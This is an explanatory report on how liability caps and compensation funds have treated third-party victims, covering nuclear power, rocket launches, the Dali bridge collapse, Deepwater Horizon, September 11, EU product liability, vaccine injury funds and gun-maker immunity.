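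The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the draft report to Congress puts the total above $200 billion, apparently counting the cleanup as well. The American cap of $16.3 billion would cover 18% of the lower figure. If each of the three reactors counted as a separate accident, the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit would be $47.8 billion, about half of the lower figure.

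Japanese victims thus received more than the American cap would have guaranteed them, but the money was there because the government was willing to finance the company, not because of unlimited liability alone. Japan ended up with contributions from other operators and a state backstop, much as in the American scheme, but it arranged most of this after the accident and never capped victims' claims.

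### Is the promise a fair exchange?

People living near two unfinished plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap before any accident happened. Forty individuals, an environmental group and a labour union sued the federal regulator and Duke Power, which was building the plants. One plant, McGuire, was on a lake about 17 miles from Charlotte, and about 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of each site.

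To bring the case, the neighbours had to show that the cap was already affecting them. They argued that without it nobody would build the plants, which would warm the lakes and release small amounts of radiation in ordinary operation. A Duke vice-president testified that he would recommend going ahead even without the Act, but that several suppliers had told him they would not take part without its protection. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), published in Environmental Law Reporter, Judge McMillan of the federal district court concluded that the plants depended on the cap.

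McMillan held that the cap was unconstitutional. He found no rational connection between $560 million and the harm an accident could do. Courts had awarded more than $1 million for a single death or serious injury, so 500 to 1,000 such victims could exhaust the money, leaving nothing for damage to homes and farms. He also thought that a low cap would give a company less reason to be careful, although he accepted that a meltdown would devastate its own finances. Finally, he objected that Congress had made the people who happened to live downwind bear the cost of something that benefited the whole country.

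The government and Duke replied that victims got a guaranteed fund and easier claims in return. McMillan found that these benefits were worth little. North Carolina already imposed strict liability for blasting, and he expected its courts to treat nuclear power the same way, so owners gave up almost nothing by waiving the defence that they had been careful. Unlike airline passengers, who can avoid a liability limit by not flying, a plant's neighbours had no choice. Payment would not be quick either, because after the first 15% of the fund a court had to approve a plan that kept money back for illnesses not yet discovered. The cap applied even if the owner had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully.

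McMillan hoped that Congress would help, but he held that this hope was not enough. In his view, the Constitution required the law to provide for reasonable, certain and adequate compensation at the time it took the right away.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision in June 1978, and no justice voted to uphold it. Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, so the challengers had to prove it arbitrary and irrational. Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, and the evidence showed that they would not do so without a limit. Any figure would be arbitrary to some degree, because nobody could know how bad an accident might be. Burger also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged carelessness, because it did not change the licensing process and an accident might ruin the utility whatever it owed to others.

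The Court compared the Act with the lawsuits that victims would otherwise have had to bring, in which a utility or component manufacturer might run out of money early. It considered an assured $560 million, together with Congress's commitment to do what was necessary, a fair substitute for that uncertain remedy. Burger thought the 15% rule would cause less delay than trying thousands of separate claims. Three justices agreed with the result but would not have decided whether the cap was valid. Justice Stewart, one of the three, saw no proper link between a lake's temperature and a limit on damages for an accident that had not happened.

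Whether the Court was right about the exchange depends on how much the company could have paid. In the $20 billion accident, if the plant's owner could pay only $3 billion, victims would recover 15% of their losses without the Act and 81% with it. If the owner could pay $25 billion, they would recover everything without the Act and $3.74 billion less with the cap. American utilities in the 1970s were much more like the first owner than the second, so the guaranteed fund was worth a lot to their neighbours.

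But the Court compared the Act only with having no Act. McMillan had pointed to other options, such as a compulsory pool of all the power companies or compensation from the Treasury. Congress could have created the same pool and left the owner liable for anything beyond it, so that victims got the fund and kept the rest of their claim. If investors and suppliers would have withdrawn without a cap, though, nobody would have built plants under that version of the law. The testimony about suppliers gives this some support, although companies asking for protection have an obvious reason to say they cannot manage without it.

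The promise of further relief is the weakest part of the bargain. Environmental Law Reporter's commentary observed that Congress had not specified how much it would pay or how firmly it was committed, and that victims could be left with ten cents on the dollar or less. Victims cannot enforce the promise in court as they could an insurance policy. Fukushima suggests that a wealthy democracy will probably pay something after a national disaster, but it may well do so without a promise, so it is hard to count the promise as much of a return for giving up a legal right.

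### How large is the subsidy?

Economists have tried to put a yearly value on the subsidy that critics see in the cap, and their answers differ enormously.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They extrapolated to losses above the cap from an official estimate of the worst accident and the premiums insurers charged for the small layer they covered. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated the subsidy in a 1998 comment on that article and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For today's 94 operating reactors, ignoring inflation, the totals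 would be roughly $2 billion, $220 million and $56 million a year.

The main difficulty is that the answer depends on accidents too rare to count. In simplified form, the yearly subsidy is the chance of a huge accident multiplied by the harm above the cap. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion of it lies above the current cap. The rest depends on the probability:

| Chance of the accident, per reactor per year | Expected harm above the cap, per reactor per year |
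|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 |

Nobody has enough experience to choose confidently between these rows. Insurance prices help only a little, because insurers sell cover for the first $500 million, and those premiums are a poor guide to what they would charge for the next $80 billion. Three Mile Island and Fukushima are two of the few data points, and people disagree about how relevant Fukushima, which was caused by a tsunami, is to a reactor in Ohio.

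Even with a correct probability, the size of the subsidy would be uncertain, because it is unclear what to compare the cap with. Without a cap, bankruptcy would still relieve a company of most of a $100 billion loss, so the cap adds less than the table suggests. It adds the whole amount if the comparison is with a rule that made every company insure fully. Taxpayers also pay nothing for the subsidy in an ordinary year. The plant's neighbours carry the risk, which turns into public spending only if Congress later decides to compensate them.

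### Insurance set launch by launch

A rocket that goes off course can kill bystanders, and the United States has accepted treaty obligations to compensate other countries for damage from launches on its territory. In 1988 Congress therefore created a three-layer scheme for commercial launches. The company's insurance covers the first part of a loss, the government may pay the next part, and the company is liable for everything above that.

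The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, sets the amount of insurance for each licence based on the "maximum probable loss". For harm to third parties, this is the largest loss that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. For damage to the government's own property, such as a launch site, the threshold is one in 100,000. The law limits the insurance the FAA can require to $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or to whatever the market offers at a reasonable price if that is less.

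To make the calculation, analysts consider how the rocket could fail at each point in its flight, where the debris would land, and how many people and buildings lie underneath. They then put a price on the harm. GAO reported in 2012 that the FAA had counted each death or injury as $3 million since 1988 without updating the figure. An imaginary launch, leaving out property damage, shows how the threshold works:

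| Possible accident | Chance | Casualties | Loss at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a fishing boat | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | $9 million |
| Debris hits a small village | 1 in 5 million | 20 | $60 million |
| Debris hits a full stadium | 1 in 100 million | 2,000 | $6 billion |

The company would have to buy $60 million of insurance, because the village accident is the worst one above the probability threshold. The stadium accident is too unlikely to count. If each casualty were priced at $6 million instead of $3 million, the required insurance would double to $120 million. The figure also depends on analysts having thought of the accident, and an unexpected kind of failure could be far more likely than the model's estimate.

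If the rocket did hit the stadium, the insurers would pay the first $60 million. The government could then pay successful claims up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, which is more than $3 billion after inflation. If the government paid $3 billion, the company would owe the remaining $2.94 billion, and victims would collect only as much of that as the company could pay. The government can pay only if Congress appropriates the money, and the law excludes a company whose own wilful misconduct caused the harm.

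The two schemes therefore protect different people at the top of the range. A reactor owner knows the most it can owe, and its neighbours bear the risk of a loss above the cap. A launch company's liability has no cap, so victims keep their full legal claim, though the claim may be worth little against a small company. In the middle of the range, the nuclear industry pays for its own accidents through the pool, while taxpayers back the launch industry. A pool would have been hard to arrange for rockets in 1988, when very few private companies launched them.

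Congress has also made the launch promise for shorter periods, generally renewing the government's layer for a few years at a time. A 2015 extension covered licences for which the FAA had received a complete application by 30 September 2025. The government's layer covers companies that applied after that date only if Congress has extended it again.

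## What happened to liability caps when disasters came?

No American accident has come near the nuclear cap, but disasters have tested the liability limits that protect shipowners, oil companies and airlines. Shipping and offshore drilling are dangerous operations rather than products, but most of the victims were third parties, including road workers, fishermen and hotel owners.

### The Dali and the Key Bridge

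Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851 to encourage investment in shipping. The Act lets a shipowner limit its liability for an accident to the value of the ship plus the payment due for carrying its cargo. Courts value the ship as it is after the accident, so an owner whose ship is wrecked may owe almost nothing. After the dive boat *Conception* burned off California in 2019, killing 34 people, its owners asked a court to set their limit at zero. Congress removed certain small passenger vessels from the Act in 2022, according to *Without Limits?*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

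The container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore in the early hours of 26 March 2024 and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers who were filling potholes. Within a week the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They valued the ship at $90 million, subtracted $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, and added about $1.2 million for freight.

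Losses from the Key Bridge collapse far exceeded the liability limit. *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* (Schuler, 2026) reported estimates of more than $5 billion in economic damage and a cost of $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion to replace the bridge. If claimants had proved $5 billion in losses and the limit had held, they would have received less than one cent per dollar lost.

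The dead workers' families would have done better than that. Title 46 of the U.S. Code requires the owner of a large seagoing ship to make at least $420 per ton available for deaths and injuries if the fund is too small to pay everyone. For a ship of the *Dali*'s size, roughly 95,000 tons, that is about $40 million. Most of the shortfall would therefore have fallen on Maryland, its businesses and the federal taxpayers who help pay for a new bridge.

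An owner loses the limit if the fault that caused the accident was within its "privity or knowledge". The court first asks whether carelessness or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. If so, the owner must show that it neither knew of the fault nor had a part in it. A company is treated as knowing what its managers and supervisors knew, including those on shore, so a sailor's mistake at sea does not normally remove the limit. The rule is stricter for deaths and injuries, because the captain's knowledge at the start of the voyage also counts as the owner's. The limit might therefore not apply to a bereaved family's claim even if it still applied to a bridge owner's.

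The *Dali* had two faults that could lead to different answers about what managers on shore knew. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the first blackout to one loose signal wire, which a manager on shore could easily not have known about. The power then failed a second time, and prosecutors blame this partly on the use of a flushing pump to supply fuel. The pump could not restart by itself after a blackout. Supervisors are likely to know how a ship's engines are regularly run.

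In May 2026 the Justice Department charged two Synergy companies and a technical superintendent with offences including conspiracy, misconduct causing death and lying to investigators. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Synergy called the allegations inaccurate and that Grace Ocean faced no charges. In June the ship's chief engineer admitted criminal conduct in an agreement that deferred prosecution (Schuler, 2026, *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision*). Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore argued that a conviction would prove that the companies could not rely on the liability cap.

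Synergy also had to show that the Act covered it. The limit protects owners, and a manager qualifies only if it controlled the ship so fully that it was in effect the owner. Judge James Bredar found that the facts were disputed and left the question for trial. Oddly, the rule gives a manager with more control over a ship's safety a better claim to limited liability.

No court has decided whether the *Dali*'s liability limit would have applied. The companies paid the federal government more than $102 million for the cleanup (Skene and Richer, 2024, *Ship owner in Baltimore bridge collapse agrees to pay $102 million*). In May 2026 they agreed to pay Maryland $2.25 billion, about 51 times the limit they had asked for. They then settled with the workers' families for undisclosed sums, days before a trial on the limit was due to start on 1 June. Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely (The Maritime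 Executive, 2026, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*).

The companies' insurance helps to explain the size of the settlement. *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the state examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not recover more. The mutual associations that insure most of the world's large ships had arranged cover of roughly $3 billion for a single accident. The companies had a reason to pay far more than $43.7 million because they might have lost at trial, and their insurance made it possible. The amount of cover also suggests that shipowners can insure themselves well above their legal limit, which weakens the argument that a limit has to be low for insurance to exist.

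The companies may get some of the money back. Maryland plans to sue the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the NTSB also found at fault. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that the state will keep the first $50 million it recovers and split the rest equally with the companies. In August, a judge in Pennsylvania ruled that the companies' own suit against Hyundai belonged in another court, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* describes their appeal.

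Many of the businesses that suffered will receive nothing because of *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 decision, rather than the 1851 Act. That decision denied a ship's hirers compensation for damage to a propeller they did not own. On 25 August 2026 Bredar applied it to dismiss claims by longshoremen who had lost work, a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth, and a sugar refiner, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. By then, claimants had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims. The claims that survived were Baltimore's for a water main, the county's for damaged waterways and shorelines, and four for cargo, according to Simpson (2026) in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*.

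A British case shows how much the wording of an exception to a liability cap can matter. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit an anchored tanker off the English coast, and a crew member died. A court convicted the *Solong*'s captain of manslaughter. The tanker's owner and the company hiring it argued that managers on shore had probably known of the captain's dangerous habits. To exceed the cap under the 1976 international convention that applies in Britain, a claimant must prove that the shipowner itself intended the loss, or was reckless and knew that the loss would probably result. The judge found that the two had no realistic prospect of proving this. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the limit at about $20 million for all claimants combined.

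After the *Dali* accident, members of Congress introduced a bill to raise the limit for foreign ships to as much as ten times the value of the ship and its cargo. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would have left the limit for American ships unchanged.

### The Oil Pollution Act and Deepwater Horizon

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Act makes the operator of a leaking well strictly liable, with narrow defences such as an act of war. It also lets people claim for income they lose because oil has damaged natural resources, even if they own nothing that the oil touched. A fisherman can therefore recover lost income after a spill, although *Robins* would usually bar such a claim.

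In exchange, the Act limited an offshore operator's liability to the whole cost of removing the oil plus up to $75 million for everything else, including lost income, damaged property and harm to wildlife. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* sets out several ways an operator can lose this protection.

One way an oil company loses its cap is if gross negligence or wilful misconduct causes the spill. Gross negligence is an extreme failure to take care. The conduct of employees and contractors also counts, so the company cannot keep its cap by hiring another firm to do the dangerous work.

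A breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule also removes the cap if it causes the spill. The claimant does not have to show that the breach was serious or that a manager knew of it. Detailed federal rules cover most of what happens on an offshore rig, so this exception may remove the cap in many accidents where damages would exceed it.

The remaining grounds concern what the operator does afterwards. It loses the cap if it fails to report a spill that it knows or should know about, refuses reasonable help with the cleanup that officials have asked for, or disobeys certain government orders without good reason. These failures need not have caused any of the damage. Suppose a careful operator has a spill that does $400 million of damage under today's cap of $167.8 million. If it reports the spill, it owes $167.8 million plus the cleanup. If it conceals the spill, it owes the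 full $400 million plus the cleanup. (This duty begins only once there is a spill to report, unlike conditions in other laws that depend on what a firm disclosed before any accident.)

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP operated the well, and a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig. BP soon promised to pay all legitimate claims, regardless of the liability cap. In June, after a meeting with President Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and other costs. It formally waived the cap in court that October, while denying that it had been grossly negligent.

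BP probably gave up very little by doing so. In 2011 the offshore safety regulator cited it for seven breaches of federal rules, any of which could have removed the cap if it had helped to cause the spill. In 2014 Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent in a ruling on its civil penalties. Fighting for a $75 million limit would have lost the company public goodwill while it faced a criminal investigation and needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. It could also afford to pay, having made a profit of more than $16 billion in 2009.

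By 2018 BP put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, but this included fines and cleanup costs that BP would have owed regardless of the $75 million cap. A 2016 settlement with the federal government and five states gives a better comparison. It was worth up to $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion civil penalty, $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources and up to $5.9 billion for the economic losses of state and local governments. The last two items total up to $14 billion, about 187 times the cap, and don't include what BP paid to fishermen, hotels and other businesses.

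People on the Gulf coast recovered as much as they did largely because the well belonged to one of the richest companies in the world. A smaller company could not have paid such sums. The law required offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the spill they might cause. If the operator had gone bankrupt, claimants could have turned to a federal fund financed mainly by a tax on oil, but at the time the fund could pay no more than $1 billion for one spill.

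Political pressure pushed BP to pay but had much less effect on the cap itself. In July 2010 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the cap for offshore wells, and some senators wanted to raise it to $10 billion. Opponents said smaller drillers would be unable to buy insurance, and neither proposal became law.

Since then officials have only adjusted the cap for inflation, which the law already required at least every three years when prices had risen significantly. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM, 2014) made the first increase, from $75 million to $133.65 million, effective January 2015. After a small rise in 2018, BOEM's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* raised the cap to $167.8 million in 2023. BOEM's *Published Rules*, whose latest entry is from May 2026, lists no further increase.

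### How easily should a cap break?

These laws differ in what someone has to do to break the cap, and in whose conduct counts:

| Limit | What breaks it | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 shipping Act | A fault that the owner knew of or shared in | Managers and supervisors, plus the captain for deaths and injuries |
| 1976 shipping convention | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that the loss would probably result | The owner itself |
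| 1990 oil Act | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule | The operator, its employees and its contractors |
| 1990 oil Act, after a spill | Failure to report, cooperate or obey an order | The operator |
| Nuclear cap | Nothing, even if the owner acted wilfully | Nobody's |

If a technician skipped a safety test that federal rules require, without any manager knowing, and an accident followed, the oil Act's cap would not apply, but the others would. If a manager on shore had known about the skipped test and carelessly done nothing, the 1851 limit would not apply either. The convention's limit probably still would, because the manager was careless rather than reckless.

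A cap that is easy to break protects victims better, but it gives firms and insurers less of the certainty that is supposed to justify a cap. It can also make cases slow and expensive. The *Dali*'s claimants spent more than two years preparing to argue about who knew what, and most settled before a court ruled on it. Making a cap almost impossible to break avoids that argument, but victims then depend on the legislature having chosen a large enough sum. Countries that follow the 1976 convention base the sum on a ship's tonnage instead of its value after the accident, so an owner whose ship sinks still owes something.

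### September 11

When hijackers crashed four planes on 11 September 2001, the airlines had no cap on what they owed to people on the ground. Victims could argue that poor security had let the hijackers on board. Within days, insurers gave notice that they would cancel much of the airlines' cover for acts of war and terrorism, and lenders became reluctant to finance companies that might owe tens of billions of dollars.

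Less than two weeks after the attacks, on 22 September, President Bush signed a law that offered the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also capped each airline's liability for the attacks, including any punitive damages, at the insurance it already had, which was about $1.5 billion for each plane, or $6 billion in total. In November, Congress gave similar protection to aircraft makers, airport owners and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center. It also limited New York City's liability to its insurance or $350 million, whichever was greater.

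These caps did not protect people who had knowingly taken part in the plot, but they did protect airlines, even in cases of gross negligence. Congress had also reduced the value of claims that victims already had. In return, the September law created a taxpayer-funded compensation fund with no limit on its total cost.

People with physical injuries and families of the dead could apply to the fund without proving that anyone had been careless. In exchange, they gave up the right to sue anyone except the terrorists and their knowing accomplices. They lost this right as soon as they applied, before accepting an award, though the fund's staff could estimate the award beforehand. For a death, the fund paid $250,000 for pain and suffering, $100,000 for the victim's spouse and for each dependant, and an estimate of lost earnings, minus life insurance, pensions and similar payments. For example,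 if a victim with lost earnings of $2 million and life insurance of $600,000 left a spouse and two children, the family would receive $1.95 million.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people with injuries. The average award for a death was about $2.1 million, and 97% of eligible families applied. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, later managed claims against BP's $20 billion fund.

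About 95 families sued instead. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss claims by people on the ground, holding that the airlines and Boeing owed them a duty of care because a hijacked plane could foreseeably crash. No jury decided whether the companies had been careless, because all the families settled, the last in 2011. Most of the owners and insurers of damaged property settled for $1.2 billion in 2010.

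Without the fund, the caps might have cost victims a great deal. About 2,750 people died in New York, and at $2.1 million each, their families' claims would have totaled roughly $5.8 billion. The two planes that hit the towers had $3 billion of insurance between them. If the families had all won and taken all the insurance money, they would have recovered about half of their claims, leaving nothing for people with injuries or the owners of damaged buildings.

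Whether a public fund keeps paying also depends on politics. The original fund stopped taking applications in December 2003, before many rescue workers and residents had developed illnesses from the dust. Congress reopened it in 2011 with a fixed budget. In February 2019 the official in charge announced that the money was running out and she would cut new awards by 50% to 70%. Sick firefighters and police officers lobbied Congress, which voted that summer to pay the claims in full and keep the fund open until 2090.

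## What did victims get when product claims were capped or barred?

Congress wrote the September 11 rules after the harm had happened, but legislators have usually set the terms for everyday products in advance. Under those terms, victims' rights have ranged from a claim under a high ceiling to no claim at all. European countries could cap what a manufacturer owed for a defective product, but they can't do so for products first sold after 8 December 2026. The United States has a fund that compensates people for injuries from many vaccines. It also bars most shooting victims from suing gun companies, without providing a fund for them.

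### Europe's ceiling

The European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, whether or not the injured person had bought them. It also let each country limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The limit could be no lower than 70 million ECU, which the euro later replaced one for one. Because the limit applied per defect, people hurt in 500 separate crashes caused by the same faulty brake part would share one limit. Property damage did not count towards it.

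The option was a compromise. The Council of the European Communities explained in the preamble that a ceiling did not fit the legal traditions of most member states, but that a few had different traditions. Germany, Spain and Portugal took up the option. German statutes that impose liability without fault have long included caps, and Germany set this one at €85 million. If total claims exceeded the cap, each claimant's payment was reduced in proportion. For example, if a defect injured 1,000 people and each suffered €200,000 of harm, each would receive €85,000.

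But the ceiling limited only strict liability. The 1985 directive left other national claims in place, so a German victim could also sue for negligence, which had no ceiling. Since 1968 German courts have made this easier by requiring the manufacturer of a defective product to prove that it was not at fault. The cap would therefore reduce what the 1,000 people in the example received only if the manufacturer could prove that it had taken proper care. It mainly protected careful firms from very large bills, which may be why it seems to have reduced few awards, if any.

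The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) forbids member states to let a contract or a national law limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. According to its preamble, financial ceilings would undermine the protection of individuals, just as contract clauses limiting liability would. The European Union argued this from principle and offered no example of a victim whom a ceiling had left short. Lawmakers also wanted the same level of protection in every country, which is hard to achieve when only some countries have a ceiling.

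The old rules still govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, and a victim generally has ten years from a product's first sale to sue. A German court could therefore apply the €85 million ceiling to a case that begins in 2036.

Each country must also write the directive into its own law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that it passed the law that month. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government's bill, contained no cap on liability. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Such delays affect victims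 because a directive binds governments, and a victim cannot enforce it directly against a private company.

The new rules treat software as a product, however a company supplies it, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. They exempt free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, and businesses cannot claim at all. The rules also exclude purely financial loss, much as the economic-loss rule does in American courts.

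Removing the ceiling also does not guarantee that a manufacturer can pay. The directive does not require insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate its victims through a special scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but they don't have to.

### What happens if a manufacturer withholds evidence

Under the 1985 directive, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The manufacturer usually held the test results and fault reports that would help prove this, and the directive gave the victim no right to see them. The new directive keeps the burden of proof on the victim but changes the rules for cases where the manufacturer has the evidence.

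Suppose a software-controlled heater sets fire to a house. The owner has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps photographs and a record showing that the heater switched itself on. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The order can require the company to compile a new document from its records. Judges can protect trade secrets by blacking out parts of documents or limiting who attends a hearing.

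If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the heater was defective. The European Union describes this presumption as an incentive to disclose. The owner must still show that the defect caused the fire, but the court will presume this too if such a defect typically causes fires. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

A manufacturer that discloses everything can also face a presumption. If the technology is so complex that the owner would have excessive difficulty proving the case, the owner only has to show that the heater was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused the fire. Lawmakers gave machine learning as an example of such complexity.

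The penalty for withholding evidence is weakest against a company whose files prove that it knew of the defect. It loses little if a court presumes the defect instead, and the files stay private. The directive leaves any further punishment to national law. The rule works better against a company with ambiguous files, because disclosure gives it a chance to defend itself. The duty to disclose begins only when somebody has been hurt and has sued. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a briefing from the German chambers of commerce, predicts that people will become more willing to go to court.

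### The vaccine fund

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, most claims go first to the federal fund, where the government, not the manufacturer, defends them. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

Petitioners do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. The government can defeat the claim by proving another cause. A person whose injury is not in the table, or began too late, must prove with medical evidence that the vaccine caused it. In most cases, the injury's effects must also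 have lasted more than six months.

The fund limits payment for pain and suffering to $250,000, the same sum it pays for a death. Congress has never adjusted these sums for inflation. Adjusting them would have brought each to roughly $750,000 by now. Lost earnings and medical costs that nobody else covers have no fixed limit. A person with $1 million of such losses and $1 million of pain and suffering would receive $1.25 million. The fund also pays reasonable legal fees, even for many petitioners who lose.

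Congress let some people who never received a vaccine claim compensation. The oral polio vaccine, used in the United States until 2000, contained a weakened live virus that could occasionally spread from a vaccinated child to a parent or a stranger and cause paralysis. The Act lets anyone who caught polio this way claim as if they had received the vaccine. In 2016 Congress extended eligibility to children whose mothers received a covered vaccine while pregnant with them.

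A petitioner who rejects the fund's decision, or whose decision takes too long, can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court has left few grounds for doing so. Hannah Bruesewitz was vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 1992, when she was six months old. She began having seizures within a day and was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents petitioned the fund in 1995, a month after officials had removed her condition from the table for that vaccine. They lost more than seven years later, although the fund paid $126,800 towards their legal costs.

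The family then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that the Act bars every claim of defective design. Families can still sue if a manufacturer made a batch badly or gave doctors inadequate warnings. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed to federal regulators and the fund as substitutes for design lawsuits. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that no one would then ensure that manufacturers improved their vaccines as science advanced, because regulators approve the design a company submits without asking whether it is the best available.

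In the lawsuits that remain, the Act protects a manufacturer from punitive damages if it has complied with federal drug law. The manufacturer loses this protection if it commits fraud or intentionally and wrongfully withholds safety information from regulators, before or after approval. Concealment can also remove a separate presumption that the manufacturer's warnings were adequate.

By mid-2025 people had filed more than 28,000 petitions, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the fund. The fund had compensated about 12,000 of them, rejected about 13,000 and paid out more than $5 billion. Around 60% of the payments came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury, so the 12,000 or so compensated petitions are not all proven vaccine injuries.

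In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the programme broken and promised to fix it. The secretary can add injuries to the table by regulation, after a public comment period of at least 180 days, but only Congress can raise the $250,000 limits. Some members of Congress want to end manufacturers' protection from lawsuits, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to do so in July 2025.

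### Covid-19 vaccines and the PREP Act

People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have had to use a much less generous system. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary grant immunity to those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, tests, drugs and equipment used to fight a public health emergency. The current declaration granting immunity for Covid-19 products runs until the end of 2029.

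The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the Act defines more narrowly than recklessness. Claimants must bring such a case in a federal court in Washington and support it with clear and convincing evidence.

Everyone else can apply to a separate fund, which depends on money from Congress instead of a tax on doses. Applicants have one year from the day they received the product, compared with three years from the first symptom under the 1986 Act. The fund covers medical bills that nobody else pays and part of any lost earnings, up to $50,000 a year. It does not cover pain and suffering or legal fees. Officials decide each claim, and an applicant who loses can ask for an internal review but cannot appeal to a court.

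By mid-2025 people had filed about 14,000 claims over Covid-19 products, and the fund had paid only a few dozen, many of them a few thousand dollars each. Thousands of claims were still undecided, so the final share paid will be higher. But the older fund has compensated nearly half of the petitions it has decided, and weak claims alone can't easily explain the difference. Officials rejected many applications because they arrived after the one-year deadline or lacked medical records, and a lawyer might have prevented both problems.

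### Gun makers and shooting victims

From 1998, dozens of American cities and counties sued gun companies over the cost of shootings. Some victims also sued, and the families of people shot by the Washington snipers in 2002 settled for about $2.5 million, most of it from the shop that had lost track of the rifle and the rest from the rifle's manufacturer, Bushmaster. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns or ammunition. The Act also ended suits already under way.

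Shooting victims are among the clearest examples of third parties, but the Act provides no fund to compensate them. State programmes for crime victims cover some medical bills and lost wages, usually up to a modest limit. Gun makers pay a federal tax of 10% or 11% on their sales, but Congress spends that money on wildlife conservation.

The Act leaves room for some claims:

- Victims can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it.
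- They can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the injury.
- They can sue over a defective gun that injures someone in normal use. This exception does not apply if a person fired the gun deliberately in committing a crime.
- They can sue someone convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a violent or drug-trafficking crime.

Buyers can also sue over a broken contract or warranty, and the US attorney general can enforce federal gun laws.

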